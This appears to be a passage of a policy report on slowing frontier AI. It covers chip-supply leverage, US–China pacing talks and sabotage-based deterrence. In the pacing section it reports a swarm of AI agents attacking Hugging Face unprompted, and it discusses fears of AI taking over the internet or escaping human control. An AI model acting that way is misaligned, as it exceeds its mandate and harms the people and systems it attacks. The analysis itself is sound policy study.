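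$$\frac{10^{28}}{0.4 \times 1.4 \times 10^{6} \times 9.9 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 7\ \text{months}$$

The same developer could reach the ceiling in MIRI's draft, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about half an hour.

A cutoff would limit the growth of American compute. If that compute would otherwise have doubled each year, a complete cutoff would leave developers with half of what they had expected after one year and a quarter after two. The financial damage would come much sooner, because investors would sell their shares before the shortage reached the data centres. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the expected capital spending of five large American technology companies at more than $700 billion for 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. For a coalition that wants to change Washington's mind, the financial damage is probably the most useful effect,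 and a credible announcement might be enough to cause it.

Members would also cut off their own supply of chips. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors for customers everywhere, and because Nvidia decides where they go, a coalition cannot easily stop only those bound for the United States. Brookings notes that Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Japan would be asking its companies to give up projects like this while the dispute lasted.

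The chip states can seriously harm the American AI industry, but they would quickly suffer too, and the limit would still require American consent. Their leverage is therefore more useful for starting a negotiation than for winning a long economic war.

### How Washington could push back

American officials could threaten the coalition's members one at a time and offer each an exemption if it left, much as they pressed flag states before the shipping vote of 2025. Brookings expects the United States to react even to a much milder effort, in which middle powers only built more AI of their own. The responses it lists are licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter terms for cloud services, the use of security ties to discourage participation, and tariffs on semiconductors and chipmaking equipment.

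The United States already objects to far smaller acts of independence by other countries. In February 2026, the State Department told its diplomats to lobby against foreign laws on how American companies handle citizens' data, according to a cable reported by The Jerusalem Post.

Imposing penalties together does little against this kind of pressure, because each member would still be better off making its own deal while the others carried on. One of the plan's authors has conceded that the first version did not deal with this problem, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Those might keep a small state in the coalition. But Japan and South Korea rely on American troops and the American nuclear deterrent, and the coalition has nothing comparable to threaten or offer them.

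On 12 June 2026, the United States showed how quickly it can cut off access to AI itself. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that the government acted because officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was minor but complied. Because it could not check users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone.

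Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government lifted the order on 30 June and that it had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described what followed between Anthropic and the administration as a fragile truce.

No ally had provoked the order, and it hurt American customers as much as foreign ones. It would be a more convincing threat if companies could separate foreign customers from American ones. Still, the order required only one letter, with no vote in Congress and no notice to users in allied governments. Under the plan's import restrictions, members would impose a similar loss on themselves for much longer than 18 days.

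The order may also have given middle powers a reason to want alternatives. While it was in force, Saif Khan, a former adviser to the American commerce secretary, predicted that growing calls for AI sovereignty would lead much of the world to favour Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin (Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026). Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no foreign government can switch it off. A shift to Chinese models would weaken Washington's influence without bringing anyone closer to a training limit.

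### The groups that governments have actually joined

The states that the plan needs have been signing up to Pax Silica, an American-led group with a quite different aim, which is to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs to AI. Seven countries, including Japan and South Korea, founded it in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* reports that Taiwan had guest status at the founding.

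The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to little. They express a wish to reduce "excessive dependencies", cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies and "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology. The declaration contains no limit on training. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other participants went a little further in the San Francisco Declaration, which describes the technologies and infrastructure they mean to protect together. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which refers throughout to "super intelligence" and its supply chains. According to a footnote, some participants take this term to mean artificial intelligence.

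Japan and South Korea have said in a non-binding declaration that they will help protect the supply chains of superintelligence. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* reports that the European Commission did not sign at first, having expressed reservations about the vague definitions and the word "superintelligence". These reservations concerned Europe's freedom to regulate and do not amount to support for a ban.

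The Dutch government's behaviour is probably the best guide to how states in the chip supply chain think. It waited until June 2026 to sign the Pax Silica Declaration, when it could do so alongside its European partners. That same week, its trade minister lobbied in Washington against the Match Act, which would restrict ASML's sales of older machines to China. Gore-Langton reports that the government hoped to win over Congress by presenting the Netherlands as a reliable partner. A government that lobbies this hard to keep one customer is unlikely to cut off several others for the sake of a training limit, unless it becomes much more afraid of AI.

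The United States may soon ask other governments to treat Pax Silica as exclusive. In an undated draft letter, the State Department tells 35 governments that Pax Silica is a commitment and that they cannot combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" (The Jerusalem Post, 2026, citing Reuters). An American official said the point was that "you can't have it both ways". Reuters could not establish when the United States would send the letter or whether the text would change first.

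The official had in mind China's rival group, the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the intergovernmental body, which is based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil and Serbia. At least seven more states, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July, Fudan University (2026) reported. China presents the organisation as a means of cooperation and global governance, but the organisation also gives China a place to promote its open-weight models.

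Kazakhstan had joined both groups, which alarmed American officials. But the draft letter doesn't mention China, and Brookings notes that the letter's wording could cover an initiative unrelated to China. It would cover a coalition set up to penalise American AI companies.

These groups make the population threshold harder to reach. India, the only country that could bring the coalition to the threshold by itself, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Indonesia and Brazil, two of the four possible substitutes, helped to found the Chinese organisation. None has promised to stay out of a third group, but each would have to consider how the superpower it has just aligned itself with might respond.

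### Selling to the other side

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks middle powers should use their chip leverage to make a more modest demand, for continued access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. In his view, they can demand this because the United States needs them to beat China. If Washington refuses, they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Davidson admits that this is far outside what governments would consider today, but he expects that to change as they realize what AI can do.

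This threat has an advantage over an embargo because the sellers would keep their revenue. ASML would presumably be glad to sell its best machines to China. But a company that ignored the foreign direct product rule could lose the American tools and parts it needs. Washington knows that an allied government would have to be ready for a complete break with the United States before it could carry out the threat.

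Even if the proposal worked, it would secure access to frontier models without limiting their training. It could easily speed up the race. If the allies had to carry out their threat, China would get the chips it lacks and would expect to gain more from staying outside any limit. Davidson says middle powers could demand a slowdown if the United States seemed headed for total dominance, but regards this as a stopgap that would be a large sacrifice for the United States if the danger turned out to be small.

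A coalition could use the same threat to demand a training limit from the United States. It would then be threatening to help one superpower race in order to stop the other from racing. This might make sense as a bluff, but carrying it out would be disastrous.

### Whether to use the chokepoints at all

Brookings rejects both kinds of threat. The United States depends on European, Japanese and Korean lithography, materials and memory, and those countries depend on American processors, models and cloud services. Brookings argues that this mutual dependence gives everyone a reason for restraint, and that using it as a weapon would bring on the confrontation that middle powers most need to avoid. It recommends that middle powers reserve part of their public purchasing for one another's AI systems, stockpile chips and keep the ability to move work between suppliers.

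This is sound advice for states that want to remain independent, and it would help them withstand American pressure. But it was not meant to limit training and does not do so directly. Following it would also take years. The EU's first very large AI data centres should open around mid-2028, and Noetra's model for robots is planned for around fiscal year 2030.

The plan's most direct critic is Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. Leicht praises the plan for being honest about what it would take to force a superpower to stop, but argues that these requirements make it hopeless. Members would have to stake everything on it with no way to back out, and each could profit by defecting. Leicht adds that campaigning for the plan could do harm, since Americans would reasonably resent foreigners trying to control their economy, and the campaigners' own governments would stop listening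 to them for putting a global mission ahead of the national interest.

The authors' best reply is that stopping superintelligence is in the national interest. In their view, even if Vassal's Wager turns out well, a middle power's survival still depends on another government's decisions. A leader who believed this would be hard to sway with a tariff exemption. The plan therefore requires a dozen or more governments to be deeply convinced, and the authors accept that weaker motives would give way under pressure. They also think the plan has to be carried out early, because a superpower that believes superintelligence is close may tolerate even complete economic isolation for a few years.

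Leicht concedes part of this. If AI damages middle powers badly enough, those with strong positions in the chip supply chain might try to halt AI development even though that would be economically suicidal. But governments that waited until they were that desperate would be acting late, because the United States would by then have far more chips than it has now.

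## Proposals to slow down together and the US–China talks of 2026

The middle-power plan relies on other countries to force the two leading AI powers to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, appealed directly to the US government. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked it to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not explain how to bring China in. Several writers have since tried to explain this, and they disagree mainly about what the United States should do with its lead.

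### Amodei's plan: slow down but stay ahead

The best-known proposal came on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Two developments had convinced Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI was moving too fast. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

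Under the plan, Anthropic would start alone by giving outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments during training and afterwards. AI companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, if they could verify compliance. These steps could overlap. Amodei doesn't want to halt training, but thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

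Amodei accepts that global pacing needs China's cooperation, but also wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and of chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. In a second essay at the end of November, Amodei backed the three chip-control bills before Congress (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

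In the joining condition, these controls would lower $V_{out}$, the value to China of carrying on alone, but Amodei's proposal would add almost nothing to the incentive $B$. American restraint would make China safer. In return, China would accept rules that democracies had already drafted, while the chip controls continued to hold it back.

There is still a good argument for inspecting American companies first. The United States can hardly ask Chinese companies to accept inspectors if its own companies refuse them, and evaluators would learn what they need to see while working in friendly conditions. But American evaluators inside an American company would mostly reassure Americans, and the Chinese government would want to choose some of the inspectors itself.

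### A deal that does not keep China second

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib pay more attention to what China could accept. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of throttling trade to encourage a deal that binds both countries. Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that the United States would not throttle trade if China agreed to pacing. Computing power is the obvious target, since American controls on it already hurt China.

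Whether a deal would keep China behind the United States depends on the kind of limit. If both countries agreed to progress at half their present speed, a capability gap that now equals seven months of progress would equal fourteen. The United States would stay ahead for as long as the deal lasted.

A fixed ceiling on training runs would instead shrink the gap between American and Chinese developers, because Chinese developers could keep scaling up to the ceiling after American developers had reached it and stopped. The gap might not close, since American developers would still have more chips for experiments and for improving their algorithms. A ceiling is probably the easiest limit for China to accept, but it conflicts with Amodei's aim of keeping the largest possible lead.

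The threat would also have to be conditional. The existing chip controls are unconditional, but the United States could offer to relax them as part of a deal. Relief from a restriction that already hurts may be more persuasive than a new threat.

China could also respond with its own restrictions. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that the American AI boom depends on many data-centre components from China, in addition to the rare earths that Beijing has already used as leverage. In September the Trump administration was still holding off on sanctioning Chinese companies that it accused of copying American models. A threat to throttle would be hard to believe while the administration was avoiding even these sanctions.

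### Whether the United States could slow down alone

Some writers think the United States could slow down without any deal, at least for a time. *America First*, an essay published after Moonshot released Kimi K3, starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model. If Chinese developers advance mainly by copying American models, slowing American models would slow China too. The essay calls this speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign model's capability comes from American ones.

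ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* roughly estimates that China is six to seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow them closely. Chinese companies can train on American models' answers, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and buy training data a few months later at a much lower price. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind one another.

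The estimate draws on work by the Institute for Progress, which found that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips rented abroad. That advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, and copying recovers about half of it. ChinaTalk adds that each step up in capability requires multiplicatively more compute. If the lead therefore depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio $R$, it is

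$$L = 13 \times \frac{\log R}{\log 16}\ \text{months}$$

Each halving of American compute would then shorten the lead by 3.25 months. The lead that remains after copying depends on whether copying always cuts it by half or always cuts it by 6.5 months.

| American compute still used for frontier development | Compute ratio | Lead without copying | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months |
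|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |
| A fifth | 3.2 | 5.5 months | 2.7 months | None |

These are rough figures for where the lead would eventually settle if Chinese compute stayed the same. Deep cuts are riskier, but the figures support ChinaTalk's view that moderate restrictions would shrink the US lead without eliminating it.

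AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes deep cuts in the compute used to improve capabilities. In one version, companies would have to use 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, most of which they would publish, leaving 5 percent for improving capabilities. AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5 percent would, for an effective total of about 10 percent. If companies now use half their compute to improve capabilities (an invented figure), this would be a fivefold cut, as shown in the last row of the table.

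AI Futures Project would accept losing some of the lead because the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely, close to the twelve months in Gan's model. It also doubts that racing would keep China behind, since American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined government. If they raced to build superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when it matters most.

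American companies could instead keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model. ChinaTalk reasons that if they waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would get new models to copy about six months later, and the gap might hardly change. The delay could keep dangerous capabilities away from the public for longer. But it would not limit training, and the most capable models would exist inside a few companies where outsiders could not see them.

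Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut by 90 to 99 percent the data that others can collect to copy its models. If that lasts, China will fall further behind, but it will also be relying on its own research, so a later American slowdown will do less to slow it. The safeguards seem weakest for coding agents. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but customers can still see its edits and the commands it runs. China appears to have copied more in coding than in other areas, and coding is the skill an AI needs to help build its successor. An American slowdown might therefore still slow China in one of the areas that matter most for safety.

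AI Futures Project thinks slowing down alone would gain a year or so at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades. In its illustrative example, racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over, and careful American pacing that still kept ahead of China would reduce this to about 40 percent. A remaining risk that large may be why even supporters of acting alone would prefer a deal.

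A year might be enough for the United States and China to negotiate a slowdown agreement if they had prepared. Without preparation, AI Futures Project warns, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time to make an agreement robust. If they had already installed equipment to confirm that chips were only running existing models, they could keep most of their chips working. The United States could develop this equipment before deciding to slow down.

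### Leverage for a deal or proof of containment

Supporters of chip controls think the United States can trade them for a limit on AI training, while Chinese officials and state media tend to treat them as evidence that talk of safety is about keeping China down. Both can be right, because the same control can serve either purpose, depending on the conditions for lifting it.

Chinese state media mostly agreed with Global Times, which called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China Daily compared the proposed cooperation among American companies to a club that writes its membership rules before its guest list, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports. In Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*,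 Chinese commentators argued that Amodei and the politicians who opposed a slowdown both wanted to preserve American dominance.

Amodei asked for both a slowdown and tighter controls on China in the same essay, so state media hardly distorted his proposal by describing it this way, though they have an obvious interest in describing every American proposal like this.

The suspicion extends beyond officials. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a popular post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to program at least as well as Liu does within a year and calls the competition a "cruel arms race". But Liu keeps working because other companies would carry on anyway, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone. A limit that bound every company would address the worry about the race, but Liu's distrust would remain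 if an American company still had the best model.

China's government worries about AI, including American AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws on a large scale and threaten China's critical infrastructure. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese standards authorities also want AI monitored because it may escape human control. These fears give Beijing a reason to value a limit on American training runs, which raises $V_{in}$, the value of membership by itself, as long as Beijing believes the limit would really bind American companies.

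Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in comments to KPBS "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if the United States wants China's help on frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute. So far the two governments have avoided the question by discussing the subjects separately. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told AFP that keeping chip exports out of the AI talks might improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. That is probably true, and the separation makes an early exchange of information easier. But to trade chips for limits on training, the two governments would have to negotiate over both together.

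American policy might move further from such a deal. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between using the controls in deals with China and enforcing them robustly, and calls a path between the two more likely. That middle path may be the least useful for a training limit, because Washington would give up some controls for unrelated concessions and keep the rest without saying under what conditions it would lift them.

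Washington could easily test China's accusation that chip controls are the only obstacle to cooperation by naming the terms on which it would relax them. For example, it could say which chips it would sell again if inspectors confirmed that both countries were keeping to a given limit on training. If China refused to discuss the offer, its accusation would look much weaker. If China showed interest, the controls would give Washington real leverage in negotiating a limit.

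### Anthropic's delay as an example

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. This was leadership as this report uses the term, because Anthropic accepted a delay before any rival had to.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. The effect is tiny because other companies can keep training in the meantime, and Anthropic can keep improving its methods.

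A short delay could still matter as a signal. In September the telecom analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times that "no company will actually slow down" and that all of them wanted others to do so. Anthropic has now slowed down slightly. Because the delay is short, it does little to help China catch up, which is the main danger of slowing down first.

But Anthropic's delay was a small signal and easy to reverse, so it gives Beijing little evidence about how the United States would behave under a treaty. Anthropic is one company, it gave its own reasons for the delay, and the American government did not require the delay. No Chinese developer is known to have delayed a model in response, but China took years to follow the American halt to nuclear testing, so a response within days would have been surprising.

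A more persuasive example would be a limit that the American government imposed on all its frontier developers, with records Chinese inspectors could check. The United States would give up much more than six weeks of one company's time, which is partly why the limit would be harder to dismiss.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in 2024, and that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little else followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. The two governments can easily share this aim because it restricts neither of them.

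Amodei's September essay prompted the American government to explain its position on slowing down. According to KPBS, Trump said on 14 September that calls for the administration to step in were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead. Bessent said that AI companies should answer for what they create, but that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium for the same reason.

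The Center for American Progress paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the two presidents go further at their next summit by finding a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research, and by exploring pacing.

Trump and Xi met at the White House later in September and agreed on less than that. They set up a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The Greek site InfoCom reported that the White House gave no date for the channel to start working. It was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen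 Talks* (2026).

China welcomed the agreement. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was ready to keep exchanging views. Guo also said Beijing wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which is close to the "globalist regulation" that Trump rejects. Washington might prefer a purely bilateral limit, but Beijing would probably want a wider body to approve it.

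On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He repeated the promise of a direct channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, but warned that they should have no illusions about their differences. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent did not say whether the channel was already operating.

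Bessent said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, planned for Shenzhen alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November, would advance the dialogue. The American rule on renting chips abroad, which was separate from the talks, took effect on the summit's last day. By early December, the dialogue had produced no training limit.

The measures announced in 2026 do not cap the size of training runs, slow their growth or give either country a right to inspect the other's data centres. They also do not link chip controls to China's actions on safety. The incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, and a shared method for testing models could give sceptics in both governments evidence they trust. Xi plans to attend the G20 summit in Florida in December, which would give the two presidents another chance to talk.

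## Threats to disable a project by sabotage or force

The 2026 talks gave neither Washington nor Beijing a way to stop a dangerous AI project in the other's country. Some writers expect each government to rely instead on threats to sabotage or attack the data centres where its rival trains models. Such threats might delay a project, but it is much less clear that they could make a large, nuclear-armed state accept a limit on training.

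### Why rivals might sabotage each other

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known version of the argument. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They imagine a state that tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. If it loses control of the system, every other state is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may dominate its rivals and perhaps overcome their nuclear deterrents. Its rivals therefore have reason to disable the project in either case, and a government that expects them to do so has less reason to start.

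Deterring a project by threatening to disable it has been called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a rival acts before the project succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that the threat can therefore work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged the project.

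The threatened responses escalate from covert interference with training to open cyberattacks, physical attacks and finally wider hostilities. The milder responses serve partly as warnings. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell one another how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and open them to inspection. They also want governments not to harden data centres against attack, because a state that feels safe from attack has less to fear from racing. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 for a similar reason.

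### Force in the draft agreements

MAIM needs no treaty, but some proposed treaties also allow force, including the middle-power plan, which has a self-defence clause. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, a member could use cyber operations, and as a last resort seize or disable hardware. The member would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and could not use the action to take territory or change a government.

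MIRI's draft also has members promise not to retaliate for such actions. An outsider, which has made no such promise, would probably treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war. The American and Chinese members of the executive council would review each action. An earlier version, *Article XII* of If Anyone Builds It, also required the council to report to a conference of all members.

The UN Charter forbids both the threat and the use of force between states. Carayannis and Draper, writing on superintelligence and war, note its exceptions for self-defence and for military measures endorsed by the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The Charter's article on self-defence refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one in any ordinary sense. Members of the middle-power plan would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed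 attack, but they cannot impose that definition on a state that never accepted it. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop a feared weapons programme, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is itself the act of aggression, and that norms will change as governments understand the danger. They may be right about the norms. The law seldom stops a great power that feels threatened, but it could easily split a coalition whose members joined to enforce a treaty and then had to defend an illegal attack.

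### Seeing the project and agreeing on a trigger

Hendrycks's main proposed trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that developers will approach this gradually, so no single step will clearly justify an attack. A model's abilities can also grow after training, and a foreign government would have to judge all this from outside. According to Amodei, AI was already helping to build its successors by September 2026, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly said that this crossed a line.

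Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a rival might not notice when a company's last human researchers stopped making the decisions, whereas everyone would notice a cyberattack that shut down the power grid.

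Poor information could also lead a government to attack a harmless project. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold warns that progress could be hidden or jump suddenly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself, and that inspections would reduce them. They expect recursive AI self-improvement to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond. Some critics think it could take days or weeks.

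Proponents of sabotage threats also expect them to get inspectors into data centres. MIRI calls this circular, because a rival needs to know what is happening in a data centre before it can credibly threaten to act on it. The alternative is to threaten something else until the other state admits inspectors, which is closer to blackmail. MIRI would prefer triggers that outsiders can see earlier, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in one place.

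### Doing lasting damage

Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so sabotaging a training run may destroy only the work done since the last good copy. Destroying hardware does more damage, but MIRI doubts that any attack would reach enough of it. MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides but stopped neither. A commenter on Hendrycks's *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025) writes that cyberattacks rarely disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that there are dozens of major data-centre campuses.

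*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects that attacks on a few large projects would not stop people from improving the algorithms and chips that drive much of AI's progress. It adds that if developers learned to protect their projects from sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote what may be the most damaging objection for a training limit, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. A state that gives up its project loses much the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try to continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would still have to spend heavily on protection, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a good argument that threats could slow a racing state. But to give that state a strong reason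 to stop, its rivals would probably have to threaten other things it values, and in a nuclear-armed state that is far more dangerous than threatening the project.

### Whether joining would end the threat

A threat encourages a state to join only if joining makes it safer. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a probability $r$ that the coalition will attack even after it joins. The joining condition becomes

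$$V_{in} + B - rP \;\geq\; V_{out} - qP$$

In the earlier example, the state joined because joining was worth 75 and staying out 60. If it sees a 0.4 chance of suffering the same penalty of 50 even if it joins, joining is worth only 55, and it stays out. If $r$ equals $q$, the threat has no effect on the choice.

MIRI's draft partly deals with this by requiring an attacker to state its conditions and stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended. Members can still be attacked if others find credible evidence of a forbidden project.

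### Iran and North Korea

MIRI offers Iran and North Korea as models of how to treat states that pursue dangerous technology. Neither history is very encouraging.

| Year | What other governments did | What the state did next |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | The United States promised fuel oil and help with two reactors | Froze its plutonium production until 2002 |
| North Korea, 2006 | The Security Council imposed sanctions after its first nuclear test | Tested five more times by 2017 |
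| Iran, 2010 | The United States and Israel reportedly destroyed many centrifuges with a computer worm, Stuxnet | Installed many more centrifuges |
| Iran, 2015 | Six powers agreed to lift most nuclear sanctions | Accepted limits and closer inspection |
| Iran, 2018 | The United States left that deal and restored its sanctions | Broke the limits step by step |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites | Kept inspectors out of the damaged sites |
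| Iran, 2026 | Israel and the United States attacked again | Restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz |

Both countries accepted real limits when other governments offered them something in return. In 1994 the United States also considered bombing North Korea's reactor site, and the risk of an attack may have helped produce that year's deal. But North Korea could respond by shelling Seoul, which made an attack very dangerous, and it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

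The bombing of Iran did lasting damage to buildings. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, saw no sign that Iran had tried to rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). But inspectors have lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA's last estimate, from June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's usual measure. Inspectors were also due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. They have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026).

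Force has not produced a new agreement either. After a ceasefire in April 2026, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June that gave them 60 days to negotiate over the nuclear programme and sanctions. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi said that month that inspections would go ahead, according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026), but by mid-November inspectors had still seen only the Bushehr power station. The memorandum had collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz, and on 1 December The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) described a continuing standoff, with an American blockade of Iranian ports.

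Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the United States was publicly threatening further attacks. President Trump said in November that new strikes were "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wants the war to end on terms that prevent further attacks (Xinhua, 2026, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*). Each side wants the other to move first. Iran also has an interest in keeping inspectors away, so it may be using the threat partly as an excuse. Still, it has good reason to doubt that compliance would protect it, since the United States abandoned the 2015 deal while inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to it.

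### Why a large state is different

Iran and North Korea are poor guides to China or the United States. Iran has no nuclear weapons to answer an attack with, yet it still disrupted a strait that used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil. North Korea is small and poor. Either superpower could do far more damage in return, and an attacker would have many more data centres to hit. Stolen or hidden uranium is also easier to trace than a model, which its developers can copy in minutes.

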